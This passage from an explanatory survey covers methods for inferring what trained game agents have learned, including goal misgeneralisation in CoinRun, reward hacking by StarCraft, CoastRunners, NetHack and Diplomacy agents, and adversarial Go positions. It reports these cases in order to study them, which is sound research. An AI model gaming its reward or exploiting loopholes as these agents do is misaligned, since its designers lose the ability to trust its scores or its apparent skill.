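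The rules came closer to the players' moves than random moves did when Stockfish 14 was used to measure the distances, but this is a weak test. The moves came from games between human beginners, so the study does not show that the method works for a trained agent. Popper could be run on AlphaZero's games instead, but many of AlphaZero's moves depend on long calculation, which a few conditions about the current position are unlikely to capture. Divergence could also make a rule look better than it is, because if the distance is a difference in evaluation, two equally good moves with quite different purposes count as the same.

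The second half of the study concerns Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. A Karel program might tell the robot to keep moving while the way ahead is clear and then turn left. The team trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on 50,000 Karel programs and had it write new ones for six tasks. Compared with LEAPS, an earlier method, the transformer's best program had a higher average return on four tasks, the same on one and a lower return on one. The transformer tried 28 to 63 different programs per task, while LEAPS tried 295 to 30,278. Some of the differences in return may be due to chance. In the stair-climbing task, for example, LEAPS averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.49, while the transformer averaged 1.1.

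Here the program is the player, so its code fully determines what it will do on a new map. This is a great advantage if one can use the program in place of a neural network, but the program gives no information about a network that someone else has already trained. To summarise such a network, one would have to fit a program to its recorded moves and then count how often the program correctly predicts the network's moves in new games.

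Krishnan and colleagues argue that a strategy should be understandable to players and improve their results, but they leave testing this with people to later work. Popper can combine familiar terms into a rule that no player has thought of, but it cannot find a strategy that depends on something its vocabulary has no term for.

### Language models that read the logs

Language models can write a summary without a formal vocabulary. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested this with seven agents in small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. A simple program turned each observation and action into words. For each agent, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the logs of 50 attempts and asked it to describe the agent's policy. They generated ten descriptions per agent and chose a moderately typical one, because the most typical ones tended to be vague.

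One of the seven agents chose its actions at random. Encouragingly, GPT-4 Turbo described that agent's behaviour as unstructured and did not invent a strategy for it.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of six of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the automated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students then judged the automated points that they had not made themselves, and by the same scoring 82% of all the automated points were correct. All three students who judged the claim that one agent frequently checked for walls rejected it. These figures do not account for behaviour that neither the students nor GPT-4 Turbo noticed. A behaviour absent from all 50 attempts could still occur in nearly 6% of attempts.

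In a trial with 192 people, Admoni and colleagues compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. After watching a longer video of an agent's play, 75.5% of participants said that the text was better for understanding its behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper, reports the same preference. Participants also had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents tested. With fewer than 100 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. For the agent with a narrow field of view, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

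Some participants liked the texts because they gave reasons for what the agent did. But GPT-4 Turbo had only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses. People who watch a video at least know that they are supplying the explanation themselves.

Yan and colleagues worked with much longer records, of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, and studied how its play changed during training in two ways. In the first, language models summarised each game, then each batch of games, and finally proposed 14 hypotheses about the changes, such as that the agent became more hostile to Germany.

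The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a combination of features. If x is the activity, the strengths of the features are

z = max(0, Wx + b)

where training sets the weights W and b so that the features reproduce x accurately while only a few are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable topic, such as Napoleon. The researchers had a different model, Gemma 3, read the games, so the features describe the text of the games and not the internal workings of the agent.

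They then looked for features that became stronger or weaker during training. Their autoencoder had about 262,000 features. If they had tested them all at the usual 5% level, about 13,000 would have appeared to change by chance. The search also misses any strategy that the agent used equally often throughout training. A language model labelled the most promising features, removed the dull ones and grouped the rest into broader hypotheses.

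To test the hypotheses, three experts rated them for helpfulness. Language models then tried to tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them, and 32 people attempted a similar task.

| Source of hypotheses | Average helpfulness (0 to 1) | Significantly helped language models | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
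| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the hypotheses that did worst in practice. People answered correctly every time when given the hypothesis that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area", and incorrectly every time when given the hypothesis that it struggled less with its tools. The paper's figures imply that people without a hypothesis were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

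The results for individual hypotheses are less certain than they look. There were 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, or at most about 15 each. With 15 answers, guessing would usually get between 27% and 73% correct, so many of the smaller changes may be noise. Yan and colleagues point out that the excerpts, at only 250 tokens, put the language-model summaries at a disadvantage because the summaries describe strategies that unfold over many turns. A hypothesis can be true of whole games and still mislead someone who sees only a short excerpt. The test also concerned stages of training and did not require anyone to predict the agent's next message or move.

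The researchers also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, which they report as a significant difference (t = 2.91). The published averages and spreads give that value only with 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten, t would be 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers added all ten hypotheses at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped, if any did.

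The method was more convincing at finding habits that researchers could confirm by simpler means. During part of the game, the agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent, and the features showed that it had started sending duplicates. It also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword searches confirmed both habits. The diary habit seems to have spread from sending messages, a similar action that did earn points.

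The features also helped explain why a second training run failed. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but their features began to differ at step 6, because only the successful agent learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. That agent also began speaking like an emperor, using royal titles, but with only one successful run it is impossible to know whether another would do the same.

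### Classifiers with a fixed list of strategies

A strategy classifier assigns a record of play to one of several strategies that researchers listed beforehand. The repeated prisoner's dilemma suits this method. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. A player does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Four textbook strategies are to cooperate always, to defect always, to copy the opponent's last move (tit for tat), and to repeat one's own last move after a good result but change it after a bad one (win-stay, lose-shift).

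To classify a record, one can calculate how probable it would be under each of the four known strategies, allowing for occasional mistakes, and then scale the four results so that they add up to 100%. The classifier cannot reveal an unfamiliar strategy, because this scaling divides all of the probability among the known ones whatever the agent does.

Suppose that an agent uses a strategy outside the list and defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. In a game of ten rounds, the opponent defects in the third and seventh rounds, and the agent cooperates throughout. "Always cooperate" fits every move. Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift would each have defected in the fourth and eighth rounds, so each gets two moves wrong. If players depart from their strategy in 5% of rounds, each wrong move makes the record 0.95/0.05 = 19 times less probable under that strategy, so two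 make it 19² = 361 times less probable than under "always cooperate". If all four strategies were equally likely initially, the classifier gives "always cooperate" a probability of more than 99%.

That figure compares "always cooperate" only with the other three strategies on the list. Adding a label for "none of these" would not help, because "always cooperate" correctly predicts all ten moves. The classification would fail only when the agent met an opponent who defected twice in a row, which might never happen in more games against the same opponent.

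## Action biases in video-game agents and tests on altered levels

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, must get past pits, saws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. In the original design, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a huge number of different ones. But an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level produce the same rollouts, because the coin is always at the end. To distinguish them, someone has to move the coin. More recordings of the same kind would not help, just as more games against the same opponent might never have corrected the prisoner's dilemma classifier.

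### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Agents trained from different seeds did the same, so this habit, unlike AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin Defence, does not seem to depend on chance in a single training run.

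An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, because the coin may lie on its route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This figure alone is not evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, since a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points simply by avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had a slight effect on them.

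This high baseline makes some clips much more informative than others. Suppose an agent heading for the coin would collect it in 98% of the altered levels, and an agent heading for the end would collect it in 55%. If we see the agent collect one moved coin, the odds that it was heading for the coin rise by a factor of only 0.98/0.55 ≈ 1.8. If we see it run past one, the odds that it was heading for the end rise by a factor of 0.45/0.02 = 22.5. On the original levels, both agents collect the coin equally often, so the factor is 1 and watching more rollouts doesn't change the odds.

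Langosco and colleagues also examined the agents' value estimate, which AlphaZero has too. They compared its average over 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

This suggests that the agent's aim was to reach the end wall, where the coin had always been. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued right and passed through, so the 3/n bound puts the true rate of exceptions below about 2.6%. These movements fit the aim "go right", but the agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, which fits the aim "reach the wall". Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from its value estimate would have expected it to stop at the wall or turn back.

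Running to the right past a coin is an action bias, but the agent also times its jumps and avoids enemies, and these actions serve an outcome, reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this combination goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but its behaviour serves something other than the reward it was trained on. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

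Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and then trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. This agent also collected coins anywhere else in the level.

The amount of variety needed differs between games. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese.

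### One behaviour, several aims

As the CoinRun result illustrates, an agent's behaviour in the situations it has visited does not determine its aim. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to work out a reward from observed behaviour, have long known this. Langosco and colleagues describe two reasons. First, some rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Doubling every reward in a game, for example, does not change the best way to play, so no experiment on the agent's play could detect the difference, and predicting its play does not require detecting it. Second, two rewards may lead to the same behaviour only in the situations observed so far. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" are such a pair, and a new situation can distinguish them.

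A single altered level rarely rules out all but one explanation of an agent's behaviour. The test with the moved coin was evidence against "get the coin", but its result was consistent with both "go right" and "reach the wall". The test with the permeable wall was then evidence against "reach the wall". Other explanations remain, such as "go right unless something dangerous is there" and "go towards the part of the level you have not seen". People can only test explanations they have thought of, although in Go researchers have trained opponents to find revealing situations for them.

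Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line first, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). It had apparently learned to look for the colour rather than the shape. Researchers could not have discovered this from mazes containing only yellow lines.

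In the other experiment, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. This suggests that its strategy was closer to "collect keys, and open chests on the way" than to "collect keys in order to open chests", which is how someone who had only watched it in training could have described it.

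One might also ask whether an agent has an aim at all. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide this from a path τ through the game. They calculate how probable the path is for goal-directed agents on average, and compare this with how probable it is for "devices", which follow fixed rules without any goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) w(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) w(d)

Here R runs over the possible goals, d runs over the possible rules, and the weights w give the probability of each before anyone sees the path. If p_agent is larger, the path looks goal-directed. On a small grid, the researchers constructed paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that these came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was about 7%.

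The researchers constructed the paths themselves, so these calculations test the method rather than any trained agent. The researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games and that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose. A high probability means only that some goal on the list explains the path better than the fixed rules do. A richer set of rules, such as one that included "go right and jump over gaps", could explain the CoinRun agent's paths without any goal.

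Failures can also mislead observers. One CoinRun agent, trained for about two billion steps with the coin in its usual place, failed in about one level in 200. In one of these failures it jumped into a saw that a moving enemy had briefly hidden from view. The agent had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone, so it had no way to detect the hidden saw. An observer who overlooked this might conclude that the agent had not learned to avoid saws.

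Bad luck also contributed to some of the failures. The agent sampled its actions, so it sometimes took actions to which its policy gave a low probability. One can tell bad luck from a bad habit by checking the probability the policy gave to the fatal action. If it was 1%, the agent was unlucky, but if it was 90%, the agent would nearly always make the same mistake in that situation.

### The tunnel in Breakout

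In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick disappears when the ball hits it. If the ball clears a narrow tunnel through the wall, it can get behind the bricks and destroy many of them before it comes back down. A trained agent that made such tunnels became famous in 2015, and many people took the tunnels as a sign that it was aiming for the gap.

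Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, a kind of evidence that appears to support this reading. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One way to make a map is to blur one small area of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes. For one frame from their own trained agent, the map strongly highlighted the tunnel.

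Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency map should highlight a tunnel wherever it was. They tested this in a version of Breakout that they could rearrange. They mirrored the brick pattern to put the tunnel on the other side, and in another test mirrored the ball and paddle too. They also slid the bricks sideways by different distances. The highlighting did not move with the tunnel. It weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. They conclude that the strong highlighting depended on the tunnel's location, and that the idea of an agent aiming at tunnels does not hold for all possible tunnels.

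But the test measured the maps and not where the agent hit the ball, and the same researchers found that an agent's behaviour can change without a matching change in its maps. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score, which has no effect on the game. In separate tests, the researchers reset the displayed score every so often, replaced it with random numbers, kept it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died earlier, while the highlighting of the score stayed much the same.

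If behaviour can change while the map stays the same, a change in the map is weak evidence about behaviour. The Breakout experiment therefore weakens the map as evidence that the agent was aiming, but doesn't show that it wasn't. A direct test would give the agent ready-made tunnels in different places and count how often the ball goes in. Some balls will go in by chance, so the count needs a baseline, as in CoinRun. The baseline could be the share of shots that reach the same place when the wall is intact.

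An agent could also make tunnels without aiming. If it has learned a few shots that reliably keep the ball in play, the ball will often hit the same part of the wall and eventually break through. Such an agent would make a tunnel in its usual place but would not seek out one that somebody had made elsewhere. The experiment would also have to be repeated on the agent that made the tunnel famous, because Atrey and colleagues used an agent trained by a different method.

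The Amidar experiment is a better example of what altering a game can reveal, because few people watching the agent would suspect that its moves depended on the score display. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent may have learned to use the score to tell what stage the game had reached and which moves to make there. Its apparent skill at navigating the maze would then be partly a memorised routine.

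Tests like these were uncommon when Atrey and colleagues surveyed the literature. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps, in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

### Pacing in Sokoban

An apparent action bias can also be useful. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so one careless push against a wall can make a level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This seems wasteful because the agent loses 0.1 points with each step.

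The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries internal activity over from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that pacing gives the network time to compute what to do before the agent makes a push it cannot undo. The scoring makes this plausible. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 more for completing the level, and it loses 0.1 points per step. Suppose it either solves a four-box level in 30 steps, scoring 14 − 3 = 11 points, or places three boxes and then walks around until the 120-step limit, scoring 3 − 12 = −9 points. The difference is 20 points, so a four-step detour, which loses 0.4 points, raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than two percentage points.

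To see whether the network was planning, the researchers trained probes to predict from its internal activity which way each box would move. When they changed the activity to alter a probe's prediction, the agent pushed the box in the new direction about half the time. In many of the other cases, the new push would apparently have got a box stuck. This is good evidence that the network represents a plan for the boxes and uses it.

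The researchers recorded 13,702 cycles of pacing, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. They compared the agent's plan at the start of a cycle with its plan at the same step in levels where it was not pacing. They scored the plans by how well the predicted box movements matched the later ones. The average score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% otherwise. During cycles the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times.

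A poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster improvement in cycles may not be evidence that pacing helps the network to think. In a cycle, the plan starts 49 points short of a perfect score and closes about 2.0% of that gap per step, compared with 32 points and about 1.9% outside cycles. The network may therefore improve its plan at about the same relative rate whether or not the agent is pacing. This is compatible with the explanation, which requires only that the agent pace when its plan is poor and that the plan improve in the meantime.

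The researchers also changed the game by adding a "do nothing" action, because their original agent could not stand still. They trained new versions of the agent, varying the penalty for this action from 0.1 down to 0.05 points. As the penalty shrank, the agents stood still more, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly the same. So walking in circles was not important in itself. But this result alone does not show why the agents delayed, because training would favour the kind of delay with the smaller penalty whatever its purpose.

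In another experiment, the researchers made the original agent wait for six steps at the start of each level, with its network still running, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent wait just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Waiting could therefore replace most of the cycles.

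The comparison of plans is the best evidence against the idea that the pacing is a start-up habit that wears off once the network has run for a few steps, and that waiting lets it wear off sooner. The comparison matched step numbers, so the network had been running equally long in both groups. A start-up habit would therefore not explain why the plans were much worse when the agent paced.

The delay is also useful. Six waiting steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, with a greater benefit in levels with longer solutions. In the levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, without it the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar agent wait five steps in 1,000 levels and found that its plan improved in every layer of the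 network. This supports the finding for another trained agent, although the two papers share an author.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that a small share of the cycles may be accidental. Others occur because the agent recognises that it can no longer solve a level and walks in circles until time runs out. The researchers excluded these last cycles from the comparison with standing still. A viewer who saw only a clip of the agent circling could not tell whether it was preparing its first push or had already lost. Useful pacing also does not imply that the agent compares several plans and picks the best. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, though they have little confidence in that negative result.

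### Hide-and-seek

The agents discussed so far play alone. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game from the AI laboratory OpenAI in which two teams learn by playing against each other, so each team's new strategy changes what the other has to learn. The game takes place in a simulated playground with walls, as well as boxes and ramps that agents can move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders earn a point if all of them are out of sight and lose one if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using the objects. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

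At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders started to build shelters out of boxes and lock them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter, a strategy the researchers call surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

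Surfing works because the simulation lets agents push themselves in any direction even when they are not standing on the ground, so a seeker that holds on to the box beneath it moves the box too. The strategy is unfamiliar to human players of hide-and-seek mainly because they can't do it, and there is little reason to expect it in a simulator that doesn't allow this kind of movement. The other stages also depended on the settings. When the researchers made the playgrounds less varied, fewer stages appeared, and with the smallest training batches the agents never learned to defend against ramps.

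Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far objects moved and counting how many the agents locked. These measurements are more useful for finding when behaviour changed than for explaining why. For example, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did, so each member of a three-hider team locked, on average, less than half as many boxes as a hider on its own. Baker and colleagues take the increase as a sign that larger teams divide the work, but agents that ignored each other and sometimes went for the same box could produce a similar increase. Measuring how often two hiders went for the same box would be more informative.

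To test whether the skills were general, the researchers gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. They replaced the final layer of the trained network, trained it further on each task, and compared it with a network trained from scratch and one first trained to explore.

| New task | Result of earlier training in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Predict how many boxes have gone behind each side of a wall | Slightly worse than earlier training in exploration |
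| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising because the hiders had built shelters in millions of games, yet when learning to build one around a cylinder they had no advantage over a network that had never built anything. A viewer who thought the hiders had learned how to build shelters would have expected them to learn this task quickly. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled with the rest of the game to reuse, and that the gains on the other tasks came from features it had learned for recognising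 objects and places.

The test may understate what the agents could do, because replacing the final layer removes the part of the network that turns its internal activity into actions. Most of the comparisons used only three training runs for each method, so small differences between methods are uncertain. A useful further test would place the original hiders, without more training, in a playground with a different mix of objects. If they still built shelters, the strategy would extend at least to other versions of hide-and-seek.

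### High scores for unintended behaviour

In CoinRun, the agent's reward falls when someone moves the coin, so people can detect the problem from the score. In other cases the agent scores well because of the unintended behaviour, and people discover it only by watching the agent play.

Dharna and colleagues give an example from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit is a separate agent, and the agents have to defeat an enemy team together. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards kept rising in early experiments, and the team believed the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning program could control them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and was good enough to win the battles.

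Someone reading only a table of results would have credited the agents with these victories. Someone watching only the fighting could have made the same mistake, because the units fought competently. To avoid it, an observer had to notice when the agents left the area and know what happened to the controls at that point. The researchers changed the game so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

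An early version of hide-and-seek, with no boundary around the playground, had a similar problem. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then added walls around the playground and a penalty for going too far outside it.

Sometimes the built-in score is a poor measure of success. CoastRunners is a boat race that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. In a 2021 competition for the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, although players are supposed to descend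 through the dungeon and retrieve an amulet. Dharna and colleagues also mention an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a game to feign success.

A viewer who did not know the reward could make the opposite mistake and think the boat was badly trained. Its circling scored very well, so it counts as a strategy under the definition used here, though not one the designers wanted. To judge whether strange behaviour is a failure of learning or a successful exploit, one needs to know what reward the agent was trained on and how much of it the behaviour earns.

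The reward also explained why an agent playing Pokémon Red stopped exploring. Its developer, Peter Whidden, rewarded it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from all the screens it had seen before. The agent soon left the starting house, but then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden noticed that this area had moving water, flowers and people. Their random combinations kept producing new images, so the agent could collect rewards without going anywhere. He raised the difference required for a reward so that these small changes no longer counted, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

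## Changed rules and adversarial opponents in chess and Go

A researcher can alter a video-game level by moving a coin. Chess and Go have one starting position and fixed rules, so researchers have tested agents in other ways. They have changed a rule and retrained the agent, added stones to a position, and trained opponents solely to find an agent's weaknesses.

### Chess with one rule changed

Chess players usually castle before they attack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that games without castling might be more attacking, because both kings are exposed, or less, because the attacker's own king would be open to a counterattack. Ordinary games can't settle the question, because their players have learned to rely on castling.

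The researchers therefore trained AlphaZero from scratch under ordinary rules and under nine variants, using the same settings and 1,000,000 training steps for each. For each version, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move and 1,000 at about one minute per move. Because AlphaZero is nearly deterministic, it sampled the first 20 plies of each game according to the search's visit counts and played the most visited move after that. The table gives White's average score at each speed and the estimated values of three pieces, measured in pawns.

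| Version | Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
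| Stalemate=win | Giving stalemate wins the game | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from their third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may move one square back | 51.1% | 50.1% | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may move one square sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
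| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

At both speeds, AlphaZero drew least often in torpedo, semi-torpedo, no-castling and stalemate=win chess, and most often in pawn-one-square and pawn-back chess. More games therefore had a winner when castling was banned. Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games, saw both sides attacking the enemy king at the same time.

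Some of these decisive games may reflect weaker play. In every version, AlphaZero drew more often when it had a minute per move, so more search seems to prevent many of the losing mistakes. The researchers assumed that the ten networks were about equally strong but had no outside opponents to test this. No-castling chess may be harder to play well. The researchers suggest that what is hard for AlphaZero to calculate may also be hard for people. In the first no-castling tournament between people, held in Chennai in 2020, 89% of games were decisive. These were blitz games, though, so we would need the same players' results in ordinary blitz for comparison.

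The differences in White's score also vary in reliability. At one second per move, White scored 1.5 points more without castling than with it. The standard error of that difference is at most 0.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the games are independent. At one minute per move, the difference was 0.5 points, from a tenth as many games. If nine in ten of those games were draws, the standard error would also be about 0.7 points, so there may be no real difference. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, and a second no-castling network could score differently.

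The researchers estimated the piece values with the same kind of regression that McGrath and colleagues used, but fitted it to the results of the fast games instead of AlphaZero's value estimate. All the values are relative to a pawn. In torpedo chess the knight and the queen fall to about three quarters of their ordinary values, as one would expect if these pieces were as useful as before and pawns had become about a third more valuable. The rook falls further, to 64%. That could mean that rooks themselves are less useful in torpedo chess, but the estimate for ordinary chess, 5.63 pawns, is above the usual range of 4.5 to 5.5. If a rook is worth five pawns in ordinary chess, its value falls to 72%, about the same as for the other pieces.

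### An opening that depends on castling

The network's first-move preferences also changed with the rules. In torpedo chess, its prior probability for 1. d4 was 66%, compared with 38% in ordinary chess. In pawn-back chess, AlphaZero strongly preferred the French Defence as Black, which became rare in its training games for ordinary chess.

The Berlin Defence shows in more detail how an opening can depend on one rule. The network trained on ordinary chess strongly preferred it as an answer to 1. e4. In its favourite continuation after 3... Nf6, White castles on move 4 and lets Black's knight take the pawn on e4. Castling has brought White's rook to f1, so White can next move it to e1 to attack the knight, which retreats to d6. White then takes Black's pawn on e5 with a knight, Black captures that knight, and White's rook captures a knight in return. This leaves a level position, and the game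 often ends in a draw.

Without castling, White can't play the fourth move, so the whole line disappears. Tomašev and colleagues measured the effect by estimating how widely AlphaZero's prior spreads over the 20 plies after 1. e4. The spread was equivalent to 20 billion equally likely sequences in ordinary chess and 810 billion in no-castling chess, about 40 times as many. But variety fell after 1. Nf3, from 6.8 trillion sequences to 2.2 trillion. After 1. e4, the ban removed a narrow line that AlphaZero had favoured, and AlphaZero's main line as Black now began with 1... c5.

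The size of this contrast may depend on the training run. Two of McGrath and colleagues' four ordinary-chess networks hardly ever chose the Berlin, so comparing either with the no-castling network might have given a smaller difference.

The ban could help Black in other lines of the opening. In the version Kramnik used against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match, Black loses the right to castle. Kramnik considered this one of Black's few real problems, but it is no disadvantage if neither side can castle. The move 3... Nf6 remains legal, but the researchers don't report how often the no-castling network would play it. The network's prior after 3. Bb5 would show whether it avoids the Berlin altogether or just can't play this continuation.

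Ordinary games show that White castles in the Berlin, but not whether the opening works because of castling. Retraining without castling shows how both sides play once they have adapted to its absence, and also helps explain castling itself. When AlphaZero could not castle for the first ten moves, it tended to choose slow, closed positions and castle later. When it could never castle, it often walked its king to safety, for example with Kf1 and then Kg2. This is good evidence that castling serves king safety and is not merely an action bias.

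However, the retrained network is a different agent from the original. In the CoinRun test, researchers moved the coin and left the agent unchanged, so its response was evidence about what that agent had learned. The chess experiment is evidence about which strategies the rules reward, but only indirect evidence about the original network's reasons.

A rule change may also affect one opening differently from the game as a whole. The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,000 fast games from each of four openings in every version except pawn-one-square chess. White generally did better without castling, but not against the Dutch Defence (1. d4 f5). In pawn-sideways chess, White did so well against the Chigorin Defence (1. d4 d5 2. c4 Nc6) that the opening may be unplayable, and White won every game in a smaller set of slower games. The fast games mostly test one main line per opening, because AlphaZero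 always played its top move in them.

### Positions with a stone added

A trained agent can also be tested without retraining, by giving it a position it would not have reached itself. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on positions from recorded Go games, adding one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. A strong version of KataGo with 800 simulations per move served as referee. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the referee's estimate of the winning chances by at most ten percentage points. The attack succeeded if the agent had a good move in the original position but, with the stones added, chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

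In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 simulations played at E11 instead, which saved four of its own stones but gave up a much larger gain.

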